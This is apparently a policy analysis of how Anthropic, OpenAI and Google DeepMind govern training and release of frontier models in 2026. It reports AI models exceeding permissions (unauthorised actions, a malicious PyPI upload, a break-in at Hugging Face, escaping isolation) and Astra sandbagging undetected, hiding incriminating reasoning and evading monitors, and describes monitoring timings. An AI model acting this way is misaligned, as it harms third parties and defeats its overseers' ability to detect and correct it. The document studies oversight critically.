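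Anthropic says that by 2 April it had reached two of these goals by launching its ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These are modest achievements compared with securing a model against a state, though Anthropic then replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones. It says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. If it misses a goal, it must say so in its next Risk Report, but training can continue.

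Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing how dangerous its models are and what it does about that. Under the old policy, training depended on security alone. In a Risk Report, Anthropic instead weighs all the risk that remains after its precautions and explains whether the benefits to the world justify it. The same judgment covers training and deployment. The measures for each still differ, but no rule now requires a particular measure for a particular step.

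The reports cover every model that Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. An internal model is covered if it poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than those in an earlier report, or if it does large-scale, fully autonomous research. The detailed requirements apply to models in use, so training a new model does not trigger them.

Anthropic can also justify going ahead in a report by pointing to what rivals are doing. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and argues partly that its own models add little to it, it must compare its models and precautions with those of competitors and describe its efforts to bring about regulation. When this argument plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval not only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer but also from the board and the Long-Term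 Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission. Rivals' conduct is now one consideration in an overall judgment, whereas in version 2.2 it was a ground for lowering particular requirements.

Outside review is required in one case, when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Trust can also demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic would like them to finish before the board decides but does not yet require it.

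### What still binds the company

Version 3.4 leaves the following conditions on each step:

| Step | Condition |
|---|---|
| Starting or continuing training | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions on the basis of risk assessments. No fixed level of ability or security applies. |
| Using a model inside the company | Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. |
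| Releasing a model | Anthropic publishes an analysis if the model is significantly more capable than all those it has analysed for the main risks. |
| Keeping models in use | Anthropic maintains protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against known weapons, and issues Risk Reports on time. |
| Any development or deployment | Anthropic delays if either of two scenarios involving competitors applies. |

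Most of these conditions are duties to assess and publish. The promise about ASL-3 protections comes closest to a fixed safety standard, but Anthropic reserves the right to change the specifics. It may also depart from precautions described in a Risk Report as long as it tracks and reports the change. All the conditions are voluntary, and critics still have no guaranteed period to comment before Anthropic changes them.

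Appendix A contains two promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, meaning models past the automated-research threshold. In the "Anthropic in the lead" scenario, the company has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay development and deployment until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the "Competitors have strong safety measures" scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

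Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models. If both rivals can show they have contained the risk, Anthropic must match them or wait. If only one can, neither commitment applies, however dangerous Anthropic's own model is. If both rivals fall far behind, the duty to wait returns. The commitments therefore don't cover a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy.

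Uncertainty is also handled differently now. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show otherwise. A pause was the normal response, though a careless rival could be grounds for an exception. Under Appendix A, Anthropic continues by default and has a duty to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about other companies' models and precautions. It expects that it will often lack this information. A licensing authority that could inspect every developer would have much of it.

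The appendix also covers the case where a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also said that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

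### Did Anthropic break a promise?

News reports described the change as a retreat. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had "dropped its pledge to pause development", and quoted an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, called the change the policy's most significant update so far and also described the old version as a commitment to pause.

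Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, is right that the company had always reserved the power to revise its policy. Anthropic also changed the rule before the rule had required a pause, so it did not violate the policy by continuing to train models.

Critics object that people acted in reliance on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and asked how much the company had benefited from people who believed those commitments. A commenter under Karnofsky's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that Anthropic employees had distinguished the policy from vaguer assurances about not advancing the state of AI. In almost every conversation, they had called it an explicit commitment and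 invited the commenter to hold Anthropic to it. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the company's description of the policy as a public commitment. Although Anthropic had the right to amend the promise, its public language encouraged people to think it was unlikely to do so.

According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, thinks making specific commitments is a mistake, and prefers aspirational goals. One commenter under the post praised Karnofsky for his consistency, but another disagreed because he had earlier written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. His change of mind doesn't make his new view wrong, but it does show how recently people who now reject binding conditions had supported them.

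The best evidence for binding conditions comes from Anthropic. The company credits its old policy with pushing staff to build safeguards faster, because the policy made them a requirement for launching and training models. The classifiers that block questions about weapons came out of the effort to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. Anthropic hopes that the Roadmap will create the same pressure. But missing a Roadmap goal would cause only some embarrassment, while failing to meet the old policy's requirements could have meant a missed launch or a stopped training run.

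On the other hand, a rule that a company will rewrite as soon as it becomes burdensome protects nobody, and people who believe in it may prepare less well. Semafor reported that a board member preferred responding flexibly to having the company tie itself "to the mast". If Anthropic was never going to pause for years on its own, saying so in February 2026 was more honest than keeping the promise on paper, though saying so in 2023 would have been more honest still.

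### The pauses and delays of 2026

Anthropic paused some training within months of giving up its duty to do so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Claude Mythos 5 had also uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause.

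This pause was voluntary. Version 3.4 does not require training to stop after an incident, and the old policy would not have required a stop either. The old policy's pause rule applied when a model's abilities outgrew the security of its weights, whereas in July a model exceeded its permissions. A licence copied from either version would have let training continue.

Anthropic then prepared to sell shares to the public, which required it to file an S-1, a disclosure document for investors. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would embed outside evaluators among its staff on its own initiative, but would slow down only together with the industry. Mowshowitz described the core business plan as "closing the loop", in which AI systems improve their successors, and noted that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

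Anthropic's business plan therefore leads towards the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed it, the model would count as highly capable and Appendix A could apply. A Risk Report on the model would need an outside reviewer if it were heavily redacted. Crossing the threshold would not stop training unless the evidence about competitors also fitted one of the two delay scenarios. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which makes it a weaker check than the policy suggests.

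The filing also bears on whether Anthropic could afford to pause, since the company promised in 2023 to manage its finances so that it could. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to spend on computing. That much cash would easily cover a pause of a few weeks, but a pause of a year or two would be far harder to afford with the computing bills still arriving.

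On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down alone after all. It had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. More than 100 technical employees moved to safety and security work from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety".

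The delay is stricter than the old rule in one respect, because Anthropic put off the run before any weights existed, whereas the old rule would have stopped a run partway through. But the old rule tied the restart to a published security standard, and this time Anthropic will decide for itself what progress is enough. Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

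Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models, Eadicicco reported. Some headlines confused this with the training delay, which postpones the creation of a new model. The hold on release keeps existing models from the general public, but Anthropic's staff can still use them. According to Gangwar, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model internally to improve future ones. The policy is less strict than this wait, because it lets Anthropic start using a riskier model internally before it publishes an analysis, which is due within 30 days of recognising the risk.

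The policy required none of the November steps. Amodei calls them "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them over time. They are meant as first steps towards legislation he proposes, which would block training or deployment past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This proposal is close to the rule that Anthropic gave up in February, but it would apply to every developer.

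The steps also narrow the argument about rivals to longer pauses, like those the old rule might have required. Anthropic evidently thinks it can stop for several weeks without letting careless competitors take the lead. Investors seem to have agreed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, though a single day's trading is weak evidence about how much a year's delay would hurt the company.

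## What does OpenAI require during development, and what happened when a model reached Critical?

Anthropic withdrew its pause rule before any model had triggered it, but OpenAI kept its own, and a model triggered it in the summer of 2026. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of any model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had reached Critical in hacking. The company had paused parts of its training in the previous weeks, but it restarted the largest paused run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. By early December, it had still published neither a Critical standard nor a new edition of the framework.

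### Two ceilings in the 2023 edition

In the first edition of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked four areas of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act independently. Evaluators would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in every area, once without its safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if all its scores with safeguards were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if those scores were all high or lower.

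Suppose a model without safeguards scores critical in hacking. If safeguards lower the score to medium, OpenAI may release the model. If they lower it only to high, OpenAI may keep training the model but not release it. If the score stays at critical, OpenAI must stop training, except for work that makes the model safer. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the separate thresholds for release and further training.

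OpenAI promised to protect its systems against theft by the time a model scored high. It used the model's score without safeguards, because a thief who copied the weights could get round the safeguards.

OpenAI's planned method for measuring the ceiling on training had a weakness. Evaluators would repeat the same tests with the model's safeguards switched on, and a model that has learned to refuse does badly on a test that simply asks for help with an attack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the later edition, points out that a user with a jailbreak might still get that help. The method suited decisions about training even less than decisions about deployment, because theft and escape are the main dangers during training. OpenAI counted limits on access among its safeguards and suggested that restricting a model to trusted users might lower its score, but it did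 not explain how tests of the model's answers would account for those limits.

OpenAI planned to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's fourfold one. It also planned to forecast dangerous abilities, and gave a hypothetical example. In it, staff discover a better way of prompting models and predict that one will reach Critical in hacking within six months, when its training ends. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has suitable safeguards, and an outside auditor, if the company can find a qualified one, confirms that they work before development continues. The chief executive would make such decisions on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from across the company, and the board could reverse them.

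### High and Critical since April 2025

In version 2, OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels and stopped scoring models with their safeguards on. It now assesses what a model can do and, separately, whether the safeguards are good enough. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at Critical creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

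| Area | Ability at High | Requirements at High | Ability at Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Meaningfully helps people with basic relevant training to make known weapons | High-standard security; misuse safeguards before external deployment | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
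| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | High-standard security; misuse safeguards for external deployment; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal deployment | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
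| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineering assistant | High-standard security | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

OpenAI's response to Critical is the same in all three areas. It will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In a later passage, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level with any model". This was an expectation rather than a commitment, but the update was the natural place to specify the missing standard. If OpenAI had done so before a model reached Critical, no model would have had to wait for it.

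The new rule was stricter on paper than the 2023 one, which let OpenAI continue development past a critical score if it judged its safeguards strong enough. OpenAI now has to define what counts as strong enough first. Once that standard exists, the rule becomes more flexible, and development may continue if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI also changed its thresholds for Critical. In 2023, a model reached Critical if it enabled anyone to make a known biological weapon. In 2025, it had to either enable a dangerous new threat or fully automate the process. The hacking threshold became easier to reach, because the 2023 edition required working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects", while version 2 requires them only in many well-protected critical systems. Under the old wording, OpenAI could have doubted for longer whether Astra qualified, although the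 alternative test of planning and carrying out new kinds of attack did not change.

Version 2 dropped one trigger for stopping training. In 2023, a model counted as critical if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems under the security in force at the time. The nearest entry in Version 2, a model's ability to survive and replicate on its own, is listed as a subject for further research, and OpenAI does not have to stop training a model that has it. The omission matters because OpenAI's models escaped their isolation in July 2026, though nobody has reported that they copied their own weights.

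Testing during training also became a matter of judgment, because Version 2 sets no fixed interval for it. Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment, and OpenAI chooses a checkpoint to test earlier if its forecasts suggest that the model could be dangerous during development. The critic quoted above regretted that OpenAI now hardly mentioned forecasting. OpenAI accepts that a model may be able to do more than a test shows, but the critic noted that the company adds no safety margin to allow for this.

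### How good do the safeguards have to be?

When tests suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the evidence in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways severe harm could happen, the precautions against each, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to go ahead, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A board committee oversees these decisions.

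For the High capability level, OpenAI published an appendix of example safeguards and ways of testing them, but warned against treating it as a checklist. The company might address the risk from malicious users by showing that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitoring would catch abuse in time, or that only trusted people have access. For a misaligned model, it might show that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that people and other AI systems would stop it.

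*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises this standard as "super vague" because OpenAI does not say how sure it has to be. The requirement to "sufficiently minimize" a risk leaves open whether one successful jailbreak in a thousand attempts is acceptable. It also argues that tests of a model's behaviour could not provide strong evidence that the model isn't scheming, since a scheming model might behave well in tests and cause harm only rarely afterwards. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical.

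The critic also predicted that OpenAI would do whatever its leaders wanted and that the advisory group and the board would not successfully object. They pointed out that in 2023 OpenAI had promised independent audits of its evaluations, a promise they believed it had ignored. Version 2 provides for outside testing only when OpenAI decides a deployment warrants it.

### The clause on rivals

OpenAI can also lower its own requirements in response to a competitor. Under section 4.3 of the framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards for an area of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable precautions. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information that supports this claim.

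The last condition is easy to meet if a rival has no safeguards at all, because almost any precaution is then more protective. The main constraint is therefore the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. Even if several companies each concluded that weakening their own safeguards would add little to the danger from the careless rival, together they could add a great deal.

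Competitors also affect decisions under the ordinary procedure. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk already created by other companies' released models that are past the same threshold. OpenAI does not have to announce when this influences a decision.

The clause refers to safeguards, and OpenAI has not explained whether the clause could also lift a halt to development. OpenAI also did not rely on it in its posts about Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the section because admitting to weaker safeguards is better than hiding them, but does not trust OpenAI to stay ahead of the careless rival.

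### From the July pause to the September release

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 had two causes. The first was the July incident in which models under test, not including Astra, broke into Hugging Face's systems. The second was evidence that Astra might be Critical.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a more limited and secure way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and later confirmed that this included some of Astra's training. OpenAI has given no exact dates for this pause but says it followed the incident.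 The pause was therefore a response to the behaviour of other models and was not caused by the Critical threshold.

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It intended to continue developing the model, and listed the measures it was taking so that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted and better protected the weights, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI also said it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

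The news site Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Three days later, Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

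By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements and was continuing, but a significant number of other workloads were still on hold. OpenAI moved safety research to the secured systems first. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied the models' behaviour in smaller runs. At a briefing that day, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

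On 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra, apparently the same one that had been on hold ten days earlier. The company confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

| Work that OpenAI paused | When it paused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July break-in | A limited service resumed fairly quickly, and the rest case by case |
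| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | For two weeks after the break-in | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| A large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | By 18 August | Restarted on 28 August |
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August | Resumed as each workload met them; many were still on hold on 18 August |
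| Some smaller experimental training runs | By 1 September | Still on hold on that date |

OpenAI says the pauses brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not published a figure. Its rivals did not pause with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic believed its own safety measures prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Two weeks later, it emerged that Anthropic had also paused some training. Axios stressed that neither company was actually stopping, and that the whole industry had adopted the milder word "pacing".

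### What the monitoring costs

One of OpenAI's new requirements is monitoring by classifiers, which inspect a model's internal activity with every token, or piece of text, that it produces. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first detection. If the alert suggests that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the work. Even if OpenAI meets both targets, a real attack could continue for about an hour after the first detection.

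OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. That is a smaller share of a whole reinforcement learning run, because only some of the chips run the model while it attempts tasks, and others update the weights. If a run uses 1,000 chips, 600 of them to run the model, monitoring would need roughly 120 more, or 12% of the size of the run. Constantin's description of it as "a fifth of the machine" is therefore an overstatement. Monitoring is still a large expense for a company buying computing power on OpenAI's scale, and competitors that do not monitor can avoid it. A licence that required every developer to monitor would remove that advantage.

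Before July, OpenAI monitored less because it considered less of the work risky. It concentrated on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. According to Constantin, Pachocki admitted that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Since 7 August, it has also monitored all of Astra's tool use.

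### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026, and it placed GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level. Astra was much stronger. OpenAI reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because a perfect score may mean that the answers were in the training data, evaluators built a new test from 20 serious flaws that were made public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than Sol while producing much less text. It also found and used two unreported flaws, known as zero-days, during this test.

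Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it combined the flaws into an attack that took control of the computer when a user opened a file. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but the published evidence is narrower than the threshold, which requires attacks on "many" critical systems. OpenAI described tests on one browser engine, a browser and an operating system, and concluded from its whole investigation, which may well have found more than it published, that the threshold was met. Some judgment is unavoidable, because no company can test a model against every important system. OpenAI erred on the side of caution, even though a Critical finding brings delay and public scrutiny. A company that wanted to avoid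 a halt could have argued from the same results that three systems are not many.

OpenAI had almost no warning in August 2026 compared with its example from 2023. In the example, staff foresee the danger six months ahead and intervene before training creates it. In 2026, OpenAI discovered the ability over a few days, in a model it had already trained. A development condition that applies only once a company recognises the ability comes too late to prevent the model's creation and can govern only what the company does with it afterwards.

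### The safeguards at release

OpenAI wanted to prevent harm both from attackers using the model and from the model acting without permission. It trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more reliably and set stricter limits for accounts that it considers risky. On a set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI. In the actual product, filters and account monitoring provide further protection against requests that Astra does not refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that newer models have some advantage on its fixed jailbreak tests, because the attacks come from attacker models that OpenAI had set to defeat earlier models. To check that the improvement was real, evaluators took half of the attacks from a system that OpenAI had not used in training.

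Evaluators tested Astra's own conduct by simulating the conditions of the July incident. They gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. OpenAI also described how this test relates to Astra's training and referred to its findings that models may recognise when someone is testing them.

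The most worrying result concerns the new monitoring, much of which depends on developers reading a model's reasoning before it acts, which they can often do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When evaluators told Astra to do badly on tests on purpose, it could do so without detection. When they asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions in these cases and that in other tests it broke safety rules less often than Sol. Even so, if a model can deliberately do badly without detection, the tests that decide whether it is above a threshold are less reliable. Its ability to evade monitors also weakens one of the main conditions under which OpenAI resumed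 training.

OpenAI released the model to the public in stages. It initially limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them through a programme called Daybreak Blue to people who defend computer systems. It accepted that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that the features would help defenders fix serious weaknesses but could "make attackers more effective" without appropriate safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

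### Did OpenAI follow its own text?

OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before a model reached Critical, but it did not. On 18 August it wrote, "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework". When it confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it linked to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its announcement of the April 2025 edition. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" for training.

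Whether OpenAI broke the promise to halt is harder to decide, because the answer depends on three points that the text leaves open.

The framework is unclear about when a halt must begin. On 7 August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical ability. Anthropic's old rules would have counted that uncertainty as crossing the threshold, but OpenAI's do not. The framework requires additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, and OpenAI did add them. On a strict reading, the duty to halt may therefore have begun only with the finding announced on 1 September.

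It is also unclear what OpenAI has to specify, and to whom. The framework does not require it to publish the Critical standard. OpenAI introduced new safety and security requirements before it restarted the large run, and it can argue that these were the standard. Its 1 September post also described in general terms what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve, such as preventing attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. But this description falls well short of the published appendix for High. The post came four days after the restart and contains no test that would show an outsider whether OpenAI had met the standard.

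It remains unclear what "further development" covers. A complete halt would have stopped OpenAI from training Astra to refuse attacks, which would have been absurd. The 2023 edition allowed work that made a model safer. The 2025 edition lacks this exception, though most readers would assume it. The large run is the clearest case of further development in the episode, because OpenAI does not describe it as safety work, and it was for future versions of a model that the company suspected was Critical and confirmed as Critical four days later.

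OpenAI can therefore defend its actions only on a generous reading of the rule. If its internal requirements counted as a Critical standard, it could restart the run and release the model without breaking the rule. If the standard had to be in the framework, or at least public, OpenAI should have kept the run on hold and delayed further development of Astra until it had published one. In its announcements, OpenAI argued for neither reading. It described Critical as a level that requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, and did not mention the halt.

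OpenAI's conduct can also be defended on practical grounds. The company stopped valuable work for weeks, restricted the riskiest features, and disclosed unflattering results. It also says, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the July break-in. A rigid halt would have kept the model from defenders while competitors approached the same ability. On this view, OpenAI honoured the purpose of the rule, which was to have adequate safeguards before going further.

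But nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the safeguards were adequate, because the standard for judging them is missing. The company set its own requirements, decided that it had met them, and published a summary. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* questioned whether the slowdown would survive commercial pressure, and pointed out that Anthropic had already withdrawn a similar pledge. OpenAI restarted the large run within three weeks of first announcing the slowdown. Commercial pressure may have caused the restart, or OpenAI may have finished the work, and the framework offers no way to tell which.

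It is also disputed whether OpenAI still has the dedicated Preparedness team that it assigned in 2023 to test models and warn about future risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. The timing was poor either way, because within weeks the company had to apply the Critical threshold for the first time.

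A licensing authority that copied this rule would also have to halt development at a threshold without a written condition for ending the halt. With a finished model waiting, it would have to write the standard in a hurry or accept one from the applicant. It could avoid this by refusing to license training that might reach a threshold until the standard for that threshold exists. Developers would object that nobody can write good safeguards for abilities nobody has seen, with some justification, since OpenAI designed much of its new monitoring after seeing what its models could do. The authority could respond with a provisional standard that it revises after each case, as long as the developer cannot make the revisions itself.

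### The position in early December

OpenAI has described its new practices in several places since the release. Its three-stage scheme from November comes closest to a successor, but OpenAI did not present it as a new edition of the Preparedness Framework or as the Critical standard. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new edition between 7 October and 9 November, and none was evident a month later.

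OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document for legal requirements, covers models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal risks from models that circumvent oversight, so it does not fill the gap.

OpenAI kept releasing products in the meantime, adding GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and a line of always-on agents that run on Astra by the end of September, and a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. For these models the company can at least cite the safeguards it built for Astra. It has published nothing comparable for the other two areas, biology and AI research. If a model reached Critical in either, the April 2025 text would still require a halt, and OpenAI would again have no published standard for ending the halt.

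## What does Google DeepMind require before release, and does it ever require training to stop?

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a level of security for the weights at every Critical Capability Level (CCL), the company's term for a capability threshold, but it has not mentioned pausing since September 2025. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, requires a halt but has no published standard for ending it. The first version of Google's framework, in May 2024, came close to promising a pause, and the second made one optional. Over the same period, Google tightened its conditions for release. A model past a threshold now needs an approved safety case before anyone outside the company can use it.

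### Security for the weights, a safety case for the release

Google sets a CCL by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and then describing the minimum ability it would need to do so. CCLs differ from OpenAI's Critical thresholds despite the similar name. Google's hacking CCL, for example, is closer to OpenAI's High threshold.

A model that reaches a CCL sets off two separate responses. Google recommends a security level for the weights, based on RAND's scale, and it begins a process for deployment that has to end in an approved safety case. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five CCLs:

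| CCL | Ability | Recommended security | Safety case due before |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ | External deployment |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ | External deployment |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm a reasonable expectation | Level 2+ | External deployment |
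| Acceleration of AI research | Has been used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Level 3 | External and high-risk internal deployment |
| Automation of AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | Level 4 | External and high-risk internal deployment |

The security levels depend on who would want to steal the model and what they could do with it. Google thinks the people who would gain most from help with a biological weapon are unlikely to be able to carry out a sophisticated theft. States might want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but Google expects AI to improve defences too, and concludes that the benefits of stronger security would not outweigh the harm to innovation. A model that automates research is more worrying, because a thief with enough computing power could use it to build something far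 more powerful.

Google introduced Level 2+ in April 2026. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 had recommended plain Level 2 for the misuse thresholds. Level 2+ adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks on staff with sensitive access, searches of training data for signs of tampering, and mock attacks that imitate advanced hacking groups. Anthropic, by contrast, stopped requiring its security to hold against many of its own employees in May 2025.

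Since version 3.0, Google's framework has specified that deployment safeguards are not required for further development, while the security condition covers both development and deployment. If a model reaches the cyberattack CCL halfway through training, Google can continue the run without any misuse safeguards or safety case, but by then it should have Level 2+ security or another reason to consider its security adequate. Anthropic used the same division until 2026, and Google states it more plainly than either of its rivals.

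### From the first warning to the release decision

Under version 3.1, a new frontier model goes through the following steps before customers get it:

1. Evaluators run early-warning tests for each threshold. They give the model tools and extra computing power, to find out what others could build with it.
2. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below each CCL. An alert means that a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment.
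3. If there is an alert, experts judge how close the model really is, and Google writes a response plan. Most plans consist of extra safeguards. If the model turns out to be far from the CCL, the plan may only adjust the alert threshold.
4. Staff build safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring, checks on users' identity and fixes for jailbreaks, while testers try to break them.
5. Staff assess the risk that remains. If the model has reached a CCL, they add a safety case.
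6. A governance body inside Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and external deployment has to wait for its approval.
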